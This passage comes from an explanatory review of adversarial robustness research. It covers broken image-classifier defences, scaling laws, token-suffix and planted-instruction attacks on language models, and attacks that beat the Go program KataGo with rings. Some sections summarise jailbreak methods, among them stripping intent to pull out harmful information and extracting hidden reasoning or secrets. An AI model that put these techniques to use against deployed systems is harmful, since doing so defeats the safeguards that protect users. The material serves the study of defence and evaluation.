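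The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. A length of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each. The panda attack moved about 150,000 values by roughly 1/255 each, which adds up to a length of about 1.5. A certificate with radius 1.16 therefore wouldn't cover it, even though no human can see the change.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They could certify correct answers for 49% of images against changes of length 0.5, for 37% at length 1 and for 12% at length 3. Adding more noise allows certification against larger changes but makes the pictures harder to recognise. At the noise setting they used for length 3, accuracy on ordinary images fell to 44%.

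Certificates also take a lot of computing. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies of the image, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.15 seconds for a plain prediction from 100 copies. The classifier also abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker can sometimes force a close vote with a change inside the certified radius. This is a problem for a self-driving car, which has to act even when its classifier abstains.

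At the usual budget of 8/255, certified results are much weaker than measured ones. RobustBench includes a network, built with a different method of proof, that is provably robust on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 images and has an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73%.

### Why most other defences failed

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and certificates cover only small changes to an image, so many researchers looked for better defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. They got past seven, all of which had made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial images.

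*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways a defence can make gradients hard for attackers to use. It may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. It may add randomness, which changes the gradient's direction on every run. Or it may pass the image through a network so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Attackers can get around each of these, for instance by averaging the gradient over many runs to counter randomness.

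After 2018, researchers knew to test their defences with adaptive attacks, and many did. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences that had been published at leading conferences and tested by their inventors with such attacks, and got past them all. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. The team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be fitted to the defence it targets.

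The 2018 result is better evidence of how often defences fail, because it covers a whole year's accepted papers at one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different kinds, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate a general failure rate. It does show that researchers were bad at attacking the defences they had designed, even when they knew they had to.

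Some of the failures were elementary. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence from a top security conference. The defended classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images. When he ran the inventors' own attack, the classifier's accuracy rose to about 100%, a sign that something was wrong with the attack. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

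### A recent case

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more carefully thought-out defence, which briefly looked like a new way to get robustness. It started from the fact that people never see an object as a single still image, because our eyes constantly make tiny movements and vision is blurrier away from the centre of the gaze. The classifier therefore receives several versions of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour.

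They also noticed that an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a car often fails to fool its earlier layers, which still respond to a dog. So they took predictions from several layers and combined them with a rule called CrossMax. It rescales the scores and then uses, for example, only the third-highest score for each class. An attacker therefore has to fool several layers at once, whereas in an average one badly fooled layer could outweigh the others.

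Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no adversarial training, and about 78% with a little. The 78% figure would have beaten the record by about five points. They also had reason to think the robustness was real, because when they altered an image to change the classifier's output to another class, the changes looked to people like that class. This often happens with robust networks but not with fragile ones.

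Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the released code. Under AutoAttack, the standard set of automated attacks behind RobustBench, it scored 61.8%. They then strengthened the attack step by step:

- An ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps brought robust accuracy down to 54.0%.
- Developing the attack on a copy that used a plain average in place of CrossMax, and then using the resulting images on the real classifier, brought it to 32.6%.
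- Averaging the gradient over the classifier's random noise brought it to 27.5%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different error function brought it to 11.3%.

CrossMax and the randomness had mostly hidden the adversarial images from gradient methods. None of the attacks was new, and Zhang and colleagues say that breaking a defence now mainly means trying known techniques until one works. They also tested the original evaluation with an existing check that Fort and Lakshminarayanan could have run before publishing. The check involved rebuilding the end of the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version nearby, and the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

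Fort found that a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation had allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. The corrected figures come from only 100 test images, but a fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the version with adversarial training because its code and models were not public. The 78% claim is therefore unconfirmed, and the simpler version's large drop in accuracy is a good reason to doubt it.

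### The record by year

RobustBench lists published classifiers with the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported for each. The table gives each year's best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255, taken from the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. The years are those RobustBench gives for each entry's conference, journal or preprint.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Extra training images |
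|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | none |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | yes |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | yes |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | yes |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% | yes |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |
| 2025 | no entry | | |
| 2026, to April | no entry | | |

The record rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020, and by about 8 in the next four years. Carlini said in his talk that progress had stopped after 2020. That is fair for 2021 and 2022 but a little harsh for 2023 and 2024, when training on huge numbers of computer-generated images raised the record again. Every classifier in the table uses adversarial training, so the gains came from improving that 2017 method and giving it more data rather than from a new kind of defence.

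The leaderboard has had no entries since 2024, and its data don't show why. Researchers may have run out of ways to improve the score, or they may have moved on to language models.

A stronger attack has since overturned an apparent record from 2024. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a filter inside the classifier that scores 73.71%. The filter replaces any internal signal close to its average value with that average, which blocks small variations. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 75.28%, the figure Bunzel uses to rank this classifier first. But the filter also blocks gradients for signals near the average. Amini and colleagues knew this because it made the filter difficult to train with, so they added it after training. An attack that works around the missing gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the classifier without the filter. With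 another base network, which scores 71.07% alone, the filter gave 72.08% at first and 68.94% under the stronger attack.

ImageNet is closer to real photography, and scores are lower even though the usual perturbation budget is half as large, at 4/255. The best figure before MeanSparse was 59.56%. Amini and colleagues reported 62.12% with MeanSparse, again under AutoAttack, but the older figure is safer to rely on given what happened on CIFAR-10.

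### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Papers on robust classifiers usually report the new model's accuracy on ordinary images, but not that of an undefended classifier. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 robust models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers average 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images, while the best undefended classifier reaches 99.5%, so the robust ones make about 13 times as many mistakes. The ten most robust models are 13 points behind on ImageNet and 21 points behind on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small pictures.

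Part of this gap arises because the best undefended classifiers use better designs and much larger collections of training images. When Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same design, the average gap fell from 17.9 points to 8.5 on ImageNet and from 12.0 to 7.6 on CIFAR-10. About half of his matches across all the benchmarks used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. All the ImageNet matches were exact, so 8.5 points is the best single estimate of the average gap due to robustness.

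Robust classifiers may come to lose less accuracy on ordinary images. RobustBench includes a combination of a robust network and an ordinary one that classifies 95.19% of images correctly ordinarily and 69.71% under attack. Whether some loss is unavoidable is partly a mathematical question.

### Slower than forecasters expected

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest in which forecasters predicted the best results on four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was one of them. Another was MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The results for June 2022 were:

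| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark where progress was slower than predicted. Robustness seems not to have improved at all, since 66.6% matches a classifier that RobustBench dates to March 2021, before the contest opened. The record first passed the forecast of 70.4% in 2023, about a year late. On MATH, the forecasters expected 52% in June 2025, and models came within two points of that three years early.

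A four-point miss is weak evidence by itself. The result was within the range the forecasters considered plausible, while the results on MATH and MMLU were outside their 90% intervals. The prizes were also small, about $20 per participant for each question. The contrast between the benchmarks is more informative, because the same people made all the predictions at the same time, and their error on robustness was in the opposite direction from their errors on MATH and MMLU.

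Progress was slow despite the large number of papers. Carlini spoke of more than 9,000 in ten years, and his running list had 13,697 entries by September 2025. A continuation of the list at Waseda University adds 2,806 up to 1 September 2026, or more than 240 a month. A program chose these later papers by their similarity to the earlier ones, and the list also includes work on jailbreaks and corrupted training data. Only some of the 16,500 papers therefore concern small changes to images, and many of those present attacks. Even so, few problems in machine learning have had this much attention, which makes it hard to believe that researchers have overlooked an easy fix.

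FAR.AI's argument that far more money might succeed survives this evidence better, because the papers show only what research on the present scale produces.

### Does the benchmark matter?

Real attackers, such as those who used stickers, wigs and cropped logos, seldom need to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Carlini himself said that turning cats into guacamole "is not a real threat". If robustness to small changes is a poor predictor of robustness to real attacks, a decade of slow progress on it may be weak evidence about whether AI systems will be secure.

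A high benchmark score can make a classifier look too safe against attackers like these, but the benchmark can also make classifiers look too weak, because it gives the attacker full knowledge of the network. Mądry and colleagues also tested their classifier against attackers who knew less. It got 87.3% of images right with no attack and 45.8% right against an attacker who had the network itself. When the attacker had to develop the attack on a separately trained copy, it got 64.2% right, and when that copy had received only ordinary training, 86.0%. The least informed attacker therefore lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. The attackers who used copies never sent queries to the classifier, which would have helped them, but many real attackers also know less than the benchmark assumes.

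The benchmark is a poor measure of how secure a product is, but it is better evidence about how research has gone. Small changes to images are the most clearly defined version of the problem and the one with the best tools for checking an answer, yet researchers still made slow progress and repeatedly believed in defences that didn't work. New claims of robustness for other systems deserve at least as much suspicion as those for image classifiers, especially when only a defence's inventors have tested it.

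It is less clear whether other versions of the problem are also harder to solve. Carlini thinks the image problem may have been too hard, since the attacker can see everything and change any pixel. When Gleave asked him after the talk whether text might be easier to defend, he agreed that it could be. An attacker can make tiny adjustments to about a million numbers in an image classifier's input, but has only a limited choice for each word in a thousand-word prompt. Carlini worried about how to know when somebody has succeeded. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for images works, but he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model.

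## Whether larger models and more computing power bring robustness

AI systems have become more capable largely because developers train bigger models on more data with more computing power. If this also makes systems harder to fool, developers could achieve robustness without a new idea. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI proposed to check this by comparing how steeply capability and robustness rise with scale, since robustness catches up only if it rises faster.

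### Reading the slopes from published records

FAR.AI suggested starting with existing records. Between the RobustBench records of 2018 and 2024, the robust and ordinary error rates on CIFAR-10 both roughly halved, with no sign of robustness catching up. Robust accuracy rose by about 30 points and ordinary accuracy by less than 7, but error rates are a fairer comparison because ordinary accuracy had little room left to rise. Robustness also fell far behind capabilities in other fields, such as mathematics, where language models beat forecasts by years.

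Records like these mix the effect of scale with the effect of better methods. Separating the two requires training many models that differ only in size and data. In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no quantitative law relating robustness to scale, but it cited some encouraging experiments with images. Deeper networks were more robust with little change in ordinary accuracy, and extra unlabelled images improved robust accuracy more than ordinary accuracy.

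### A scaling law for image classifiers

Bartoldson and colleagues worked out such a law in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the paper that set the 2024 record. They carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, all with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. Their networks had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, and most runs used between 5 million and 100 million computer-generated images. One version of the law has the form

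L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the network's error (a mixture of its error on ordinary and on attacked images), N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images.

If the computer-generated images were indistinguishable from real ones, the fitted values would be A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Less realistic images change B and E. A second formula, robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, converts the error L into a score. Because L could not fall below 0.48 at any scale, robust accuracy would not exceed about 90%.

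The record network is a good test of the formula, because it trained on 500 million images, five times as many as any run behind this fit. It has 366 million parameters. For images of the quality it used, B is about 7.5 and E about 0.56, so

L ≈ 6.69/(366 million)^0.24 + 7.5/(500 million)^0.23 + 0.56 ≈ 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.56 = 0.694.

This corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 74%, and the network scored 73.71%. (The match is slightly flattering, because the formula refers to a weaker attack that usually gives scores about a point higher.)

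If a developer makes both the network and the data ten times larger, training takes 100 times as much computing, because the computing required is proportional to N × D. The first two terms together fall from 0.134 to 0.078, and robust accuracy rises to about 78%. Another 100-fold increase in computing raises it to about 80%. With images of this quality, the limit is about 84%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited perfect images, current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach the human score, which they put at around 90%. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024, or 75 years on a million of them.

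The exact number of years is not very meaningful, because the human score is just below the formula's ceiling, where each further gain takes enormously more computing. By the same formula, a score of 85% would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, several hundred thousand times fewer than the human score. Another version of the law, fitted to more of the runs, puts E at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the ceiling to about 87% and put the human score out of reach of any amount of computing. Under either version, a tenfold increase in computing removes only about a quarter of the error that scale can remove. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better training algorithms and network designs.

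### Images that fool people too

To find out why the formula has a ceiling below 100%, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. The people got about 64% of them right. If the people and GPT-4 also classified correctly the 7,371 images that the network got right, the people would score 90.46% on the whole test set and GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

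The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four viewers recognised it, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, the attack spoiled 727 images. Some no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the spoiled images, most viewers saw the same wrong thing as the network, such as a dog where the original showed a horse.

Leaving out the spoiled images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so spoiled images don't explain why the network does worse than people, although they do explain why nobody can score 100% on this benchmark.

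These pictures also bear on the disagreement between Fort and FAR.AI over whether people have adversarial inputs. The viewers had unlimited time, and small changes still made them see the wrong animal. But the pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so they show much less detail than a normal photograph. The attack was also aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might have fooled them more often. There were only three viewers, all from the same research group, so the close agreement between the human score and the formula's ceiling could be partly luck.

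### What more data does

Making a network larger is often the wrong way to use computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record-holding network had too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested the effect of data alone. They trained networks with certified robustness on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller subsets so that every network used the same amount of computing. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points to certified robust accuracy, for changes of length up to 36/255. Extra computing without extra data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. The networks were large enough to learn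 the training images almost perfectly, with certified robustness, but did much worse on new images.

Prach and Lampert constructed a case that shows why robustness needs so much more data than ordinary accuracy. Each input consists of 26 large numbers, each +1 or −1, and one tiny number whose sign always gives the right answer. The large numbers also determine the answer, but through an arbitrary rule. A learner can get every ordinary case right by reading the tiny number, but an attacker can set that number to zero with an imperceptible change, and then the learner must use the rule. The large numbers can form about 67 million combinations, so a learner with a million examples has seen at most 1.5% of them and has to guess the rest. Every additional large number doubles the number of combinations.

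Real pictures share some of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 patterns that account for most of the variation between CIFAR-10 images, leaving only about 2% of it. An ordinary network still classified about 85% of the images correctly from what remained. An attacker can overwrite such faint signals, so a robust network can't rely on them and has to learn from evidence that is harder to use.

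### Larger language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI and its collaborators, is the most systematic study of how scale affects robustness in language models. It used two families of models. Pythia comes in ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Qwen2.5 is newer and much better trained, and the study used versions with 500 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests were classification tasks with a definite right answer, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive.

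Each attack added a short string of tokens to the end of the input. The first repeatedly tried random tokens. The second, GCG, used the model's gradients to improve the string step by step. The third, BEAST, built the string token by token and kept the most promising candidates, without access to the gradients.

Without any safety training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that asked which of two words was longer. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed. Howe and colleagues also cite older comparisons with conflicting results. In one, larger models were slightly harder to attack, and in another, a long list of bad examples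 worked better on larger models.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach the same robustness, but they needed more computing power overall because each example takes more computation to process in a larger model.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much computing an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against a model of a given size, and how this amount rose as the defender used more computing for adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its computing, the attacker must double its own to keep the same success rate. All the slopes they measured were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much computing to double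 the amount the attacker needs. So if both sides double their computing, attacks succeed more often.

The outlook is better if the defender also moves to a larger model. At larger sizes, the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks might eventually require more compute than defence if this trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters. The slope also leaves out an advantage defenders already have, which is that they train once, whereas GCG has to search for a new string for every input.

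The training transferred only partly to new attacks. Models trained against the GCG attack also resisted the BEAST attack. When the attacker moved the adversarial string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones lost more. No model reliably kept its protection when the attacker put the string at the beginning, a simple change that any attacker could try.

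### Letting models reason for longer

Developers can also spend more computing power at inference time, when a finished model answers a question. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually do better if they may write more of them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning also makes such models harder to fool. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which they had not trained against the attacks in the study.

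In one set of tests, the model received a mathematics problem and a marked passage that it was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in that passage, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Sometimes the passage contained a long list of examples with the wrong kind of answer. In other tests, a smaller reasoning model wrote the attacks. After each failure, it received a description of how the attack had failed and tried again, up to 25 times. Both attacks usually succeeded less often as the target model reasoned for longer, and the success rate tended towards zero. The same happened in most tests with web pages that contained planted instructions.

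Longer reasoning usually improves ordinary performance as well, so developers don't have to sacrifice performance for robustness, though they do need more computing power. This is the best evidence so far that robustness can come as a by-product of capability. But the clearest gains all came on tasks with exact rules, and the results were much weaker on vaguer tasks.

When the attacking model tried to get harmful information, for example, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. It usually removed any sign of bad intent and asked for general information on the subject. Zaremba and colleagues say this happened because the automatic grader counted the answers as harmful, while the target's own rules allowed them. They compare the target to a judge in court, since more time helps a judge apply a clear law but doesn't fix a law that has loopholes. Their explanation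 is fair, but these loopholes can still give an attacker dangerous information.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. When the researchers tried the successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Going from the lowest level to the highest about doubled the number of attempts needed, which is a real improvement but wouldn't stop a patient attacker.

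Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though o1-preview resisted it much better. A defender can watch for suspiciously short reasoning. An attacker might instead lure a model into long, useless reasoning, which is harder to catch that way, but the team suggested this only as a possibility.

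### Limits of longer reasoning

Independent researchers have since reproduced part of the OpenAI result. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and varied the length of their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. It also became better at keeping a secret contained in its instructions. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on directly harmful requests, as OpenAI had also found.

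These gains depend on the attacker seeing only the final answer. Some companies show the reasoning too, and anyone who runs an open model can read it. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, a text of T tokens reveals something harmful with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. With p = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer, longer reasoning made the models less robust. One model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

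That drop is less serious than it looks for planted instructions. As Wu and colleagues point out, someone who plants an instruction usually cares about what the model finally does, and a model may repeat the instruction in its reasoning and then reject it. The danger is real for secrets and harmful information, because an attacker can copy them from the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning helps, but in a public competition, attackers made o1-preview and o1-mini reveal theirs at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

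Some agents can use tools while they are still reasoning, which creates a further problem. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models they could call tools mid-reasoning. As the reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of attacks one model resisted fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools, so this is weak evidence about commercial agents, but it suggests that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on when a model is allowed to act.

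*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesises that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, which would explain why longer reasoning helps in some cases and not in others. A model that has had some adversarial training can recognise the contents of an attacked input, and reasoning then helps it follow its instructions. In the experiments, extra reasoning consistently added more robustness to models that were more robust to begin with, and differences in model size didn't account for this. If the hypothesis is right, longer reasoning makes robustness training more valuable but can't replace it.

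### Evidence that robustness arrives by default

Robustness arrives by default if systems become hard to fool without anyone working on it. New products that resist attacks better than old ones don't show this, because companies improve their safeguards at the same time. For example, the large differences between leading models in FAR.AI's 2026 jailbreak test more likely come from their safeguards than from their general ability. Howe and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but they had all gone through safety training, and the team thinks the larger models learned more from it.

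Better evidence would come from comparing models that differ in capability but have had the same safety training, or none. The attacks would have to be adaptive. Zaremba and colleagues varied how many attempts their attacking model had, but future tests should also make the attacking model more capable as the targets improve, because real attackers will have access to better models too. The best measure to report would be the resources needed for a successful attack. If these rose at least as fast as the resources of likely attackers, over several generations of models and against new kinds of attack, robustness would be keeping up with attackers on its own.

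No study so far comes close to showing that larger models and more computing power make machine learning robust. Undefended image classifiers have become extremely accurate, but small changes to an image still make them fail. Increasing the size of language models protects them only unevenly on its own. Longer reasoning helps more, at least on tasks with exact rules. Games are a useful place to look next because they have such rules and Go programs already play far better than any human.

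## What attacks on superhuman Go programs show

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. When the opponent fills the last of these points, the whole group comes off.

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that loses to amateurs but beat KataGo in 97% of games.

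### Why Go should be hard for an attacker

KataGo consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network evaluates a position by suggesting moves and estimating the chance of winning. The search then follows the promising moves and replies several steps ahead, running the network on each new position. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

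Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. By their estimate, it plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating is over 600 points above the best human's, which implies winning about 97 games in 100. KataGo also learns by playing millions of games against itself, so it should lose games to any easily found weakness during training and learn to correct it. An idealised version of this process provably ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

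The rules also limit the attacker, who can only place a stone or pass. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) adds that Go has no built-in trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, because beating opponents is the whole task.

### Training the attacker

Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its parameters. They trained the attacking program like this:

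1. Start with a small network with random parameters, which plays terribly.
2. Let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. Train it only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
3. When it searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker wins often enough, switch to a stronger version or give KataGo more search.

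The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends after two passes in a row, and the attacker won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. The attack stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move, and a hand-written rule against early passing defeated it completely.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against a version of KataGo with that rule, and got a far better attacker. Training it took just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about a million practice games compared with KataGo's 57 million. The attacker won all 1,000 test games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched at 4,096 visits.

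Giving the Go program 2,400 times as much search, or ten million visits per move, lowered the attacker's win rate only from 97% to about 72%. With that much search, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The 72% figure comes from just 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker therefore can't simply be a better Go player that somebody found a way to train with little compute.

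### The ring

The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. The ring is running out of adjacent empty points, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring and wins the game. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group inside it in time, as amateurs almost always do.

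The mistake depends on the ring. Tseng and colleagues built a position in which one of their own programs, playing white, was losing but estimated its chance of winning at 80%. When they moved one stone to open the ring, the estimate fell to 2%, which was about right. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network uses a local rule to assess whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for larger groups.

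Other superhuman programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that people outside the team were running on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat anyone. Other players later used the same attack against several more programs.

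Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses. Years of public use are therefore poor evidence that a system has no serious flaw.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer responded with a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from ring positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker was soon losing almost every game. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still by using rings.

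Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new program from scratch, using a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The transformer program won two of three games against professionals.

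The table shows how new attacks did. The cost is the attacker's total training compute, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the target's. (Tseng and colleagues estimated KataGo's own training cost more carefully, which turns the original 14% into 10%.)

| Target | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | ring | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
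| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, from the ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, from a separate attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
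| Transformer | ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can recapture one. But a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids. The attack becomes less effective when KataGo searches with more than about 1,000 visits.

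The transformer's 467% mostly reflects how little training that program had, rather than a successful defence. Adapting the original attacker to the transformer took about three quarters of the computing power used to train the transformer.

An attacker who can adapt an earlier attack also needs less compute than the table suggests. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older ring attacker to the May network, using about 0.7% of KataGo's training compute, and it won 75% of its games.

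Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the latest attacker took a total of 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Resisting a known attack therefore takes little compute. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but it still had no general defence against rings. The new rings were hardly different from the old ones to a human player, and anyone who knew how to beat one could almost certainly have beaten them all.

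A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wrote that KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training would fix, or there might always be another exploit, however many its developer repaired. The later results fit the second possibility better, but they don't establish it. Almost all the new attacks used rings, so a network that learned the general concept of a ring might become immune to all of those attacks at once. Attacks on the repaired versions also win less often when the program searches deeply. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make KataGo impractical to exploit.

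Methods that find attacks with less computing power would make this easier to test, since the attackers used most of the computing power. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which doesn't need to train an attacker to look for situations where game-playing agents fail.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's developer began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues would have had to rework their software to attack them. Their results therefore don't show whether current versions of KataGo still have the flaw.

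### What the result says about capability

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that superhuman average performance guarantees robustness. Tseng and colleagues also found that as their transformer and a small convolutional program grew stronger during training, the original attacker beat them more often.

Still, greater capability can make a program more robust. The original attacker succeeded only on boards of at least 12 × 12. KataGo's developer regards Go on an 8 × 8 board as tentatively solved, and a program that plays almost perfectly has no serious weakness to exploit. On a full board, KataGo can be superhuman by a wide margin and still far from perfect. Tseng and colleagues don't expect machine-learning systems to come close to perfect on complex real-world tasks.

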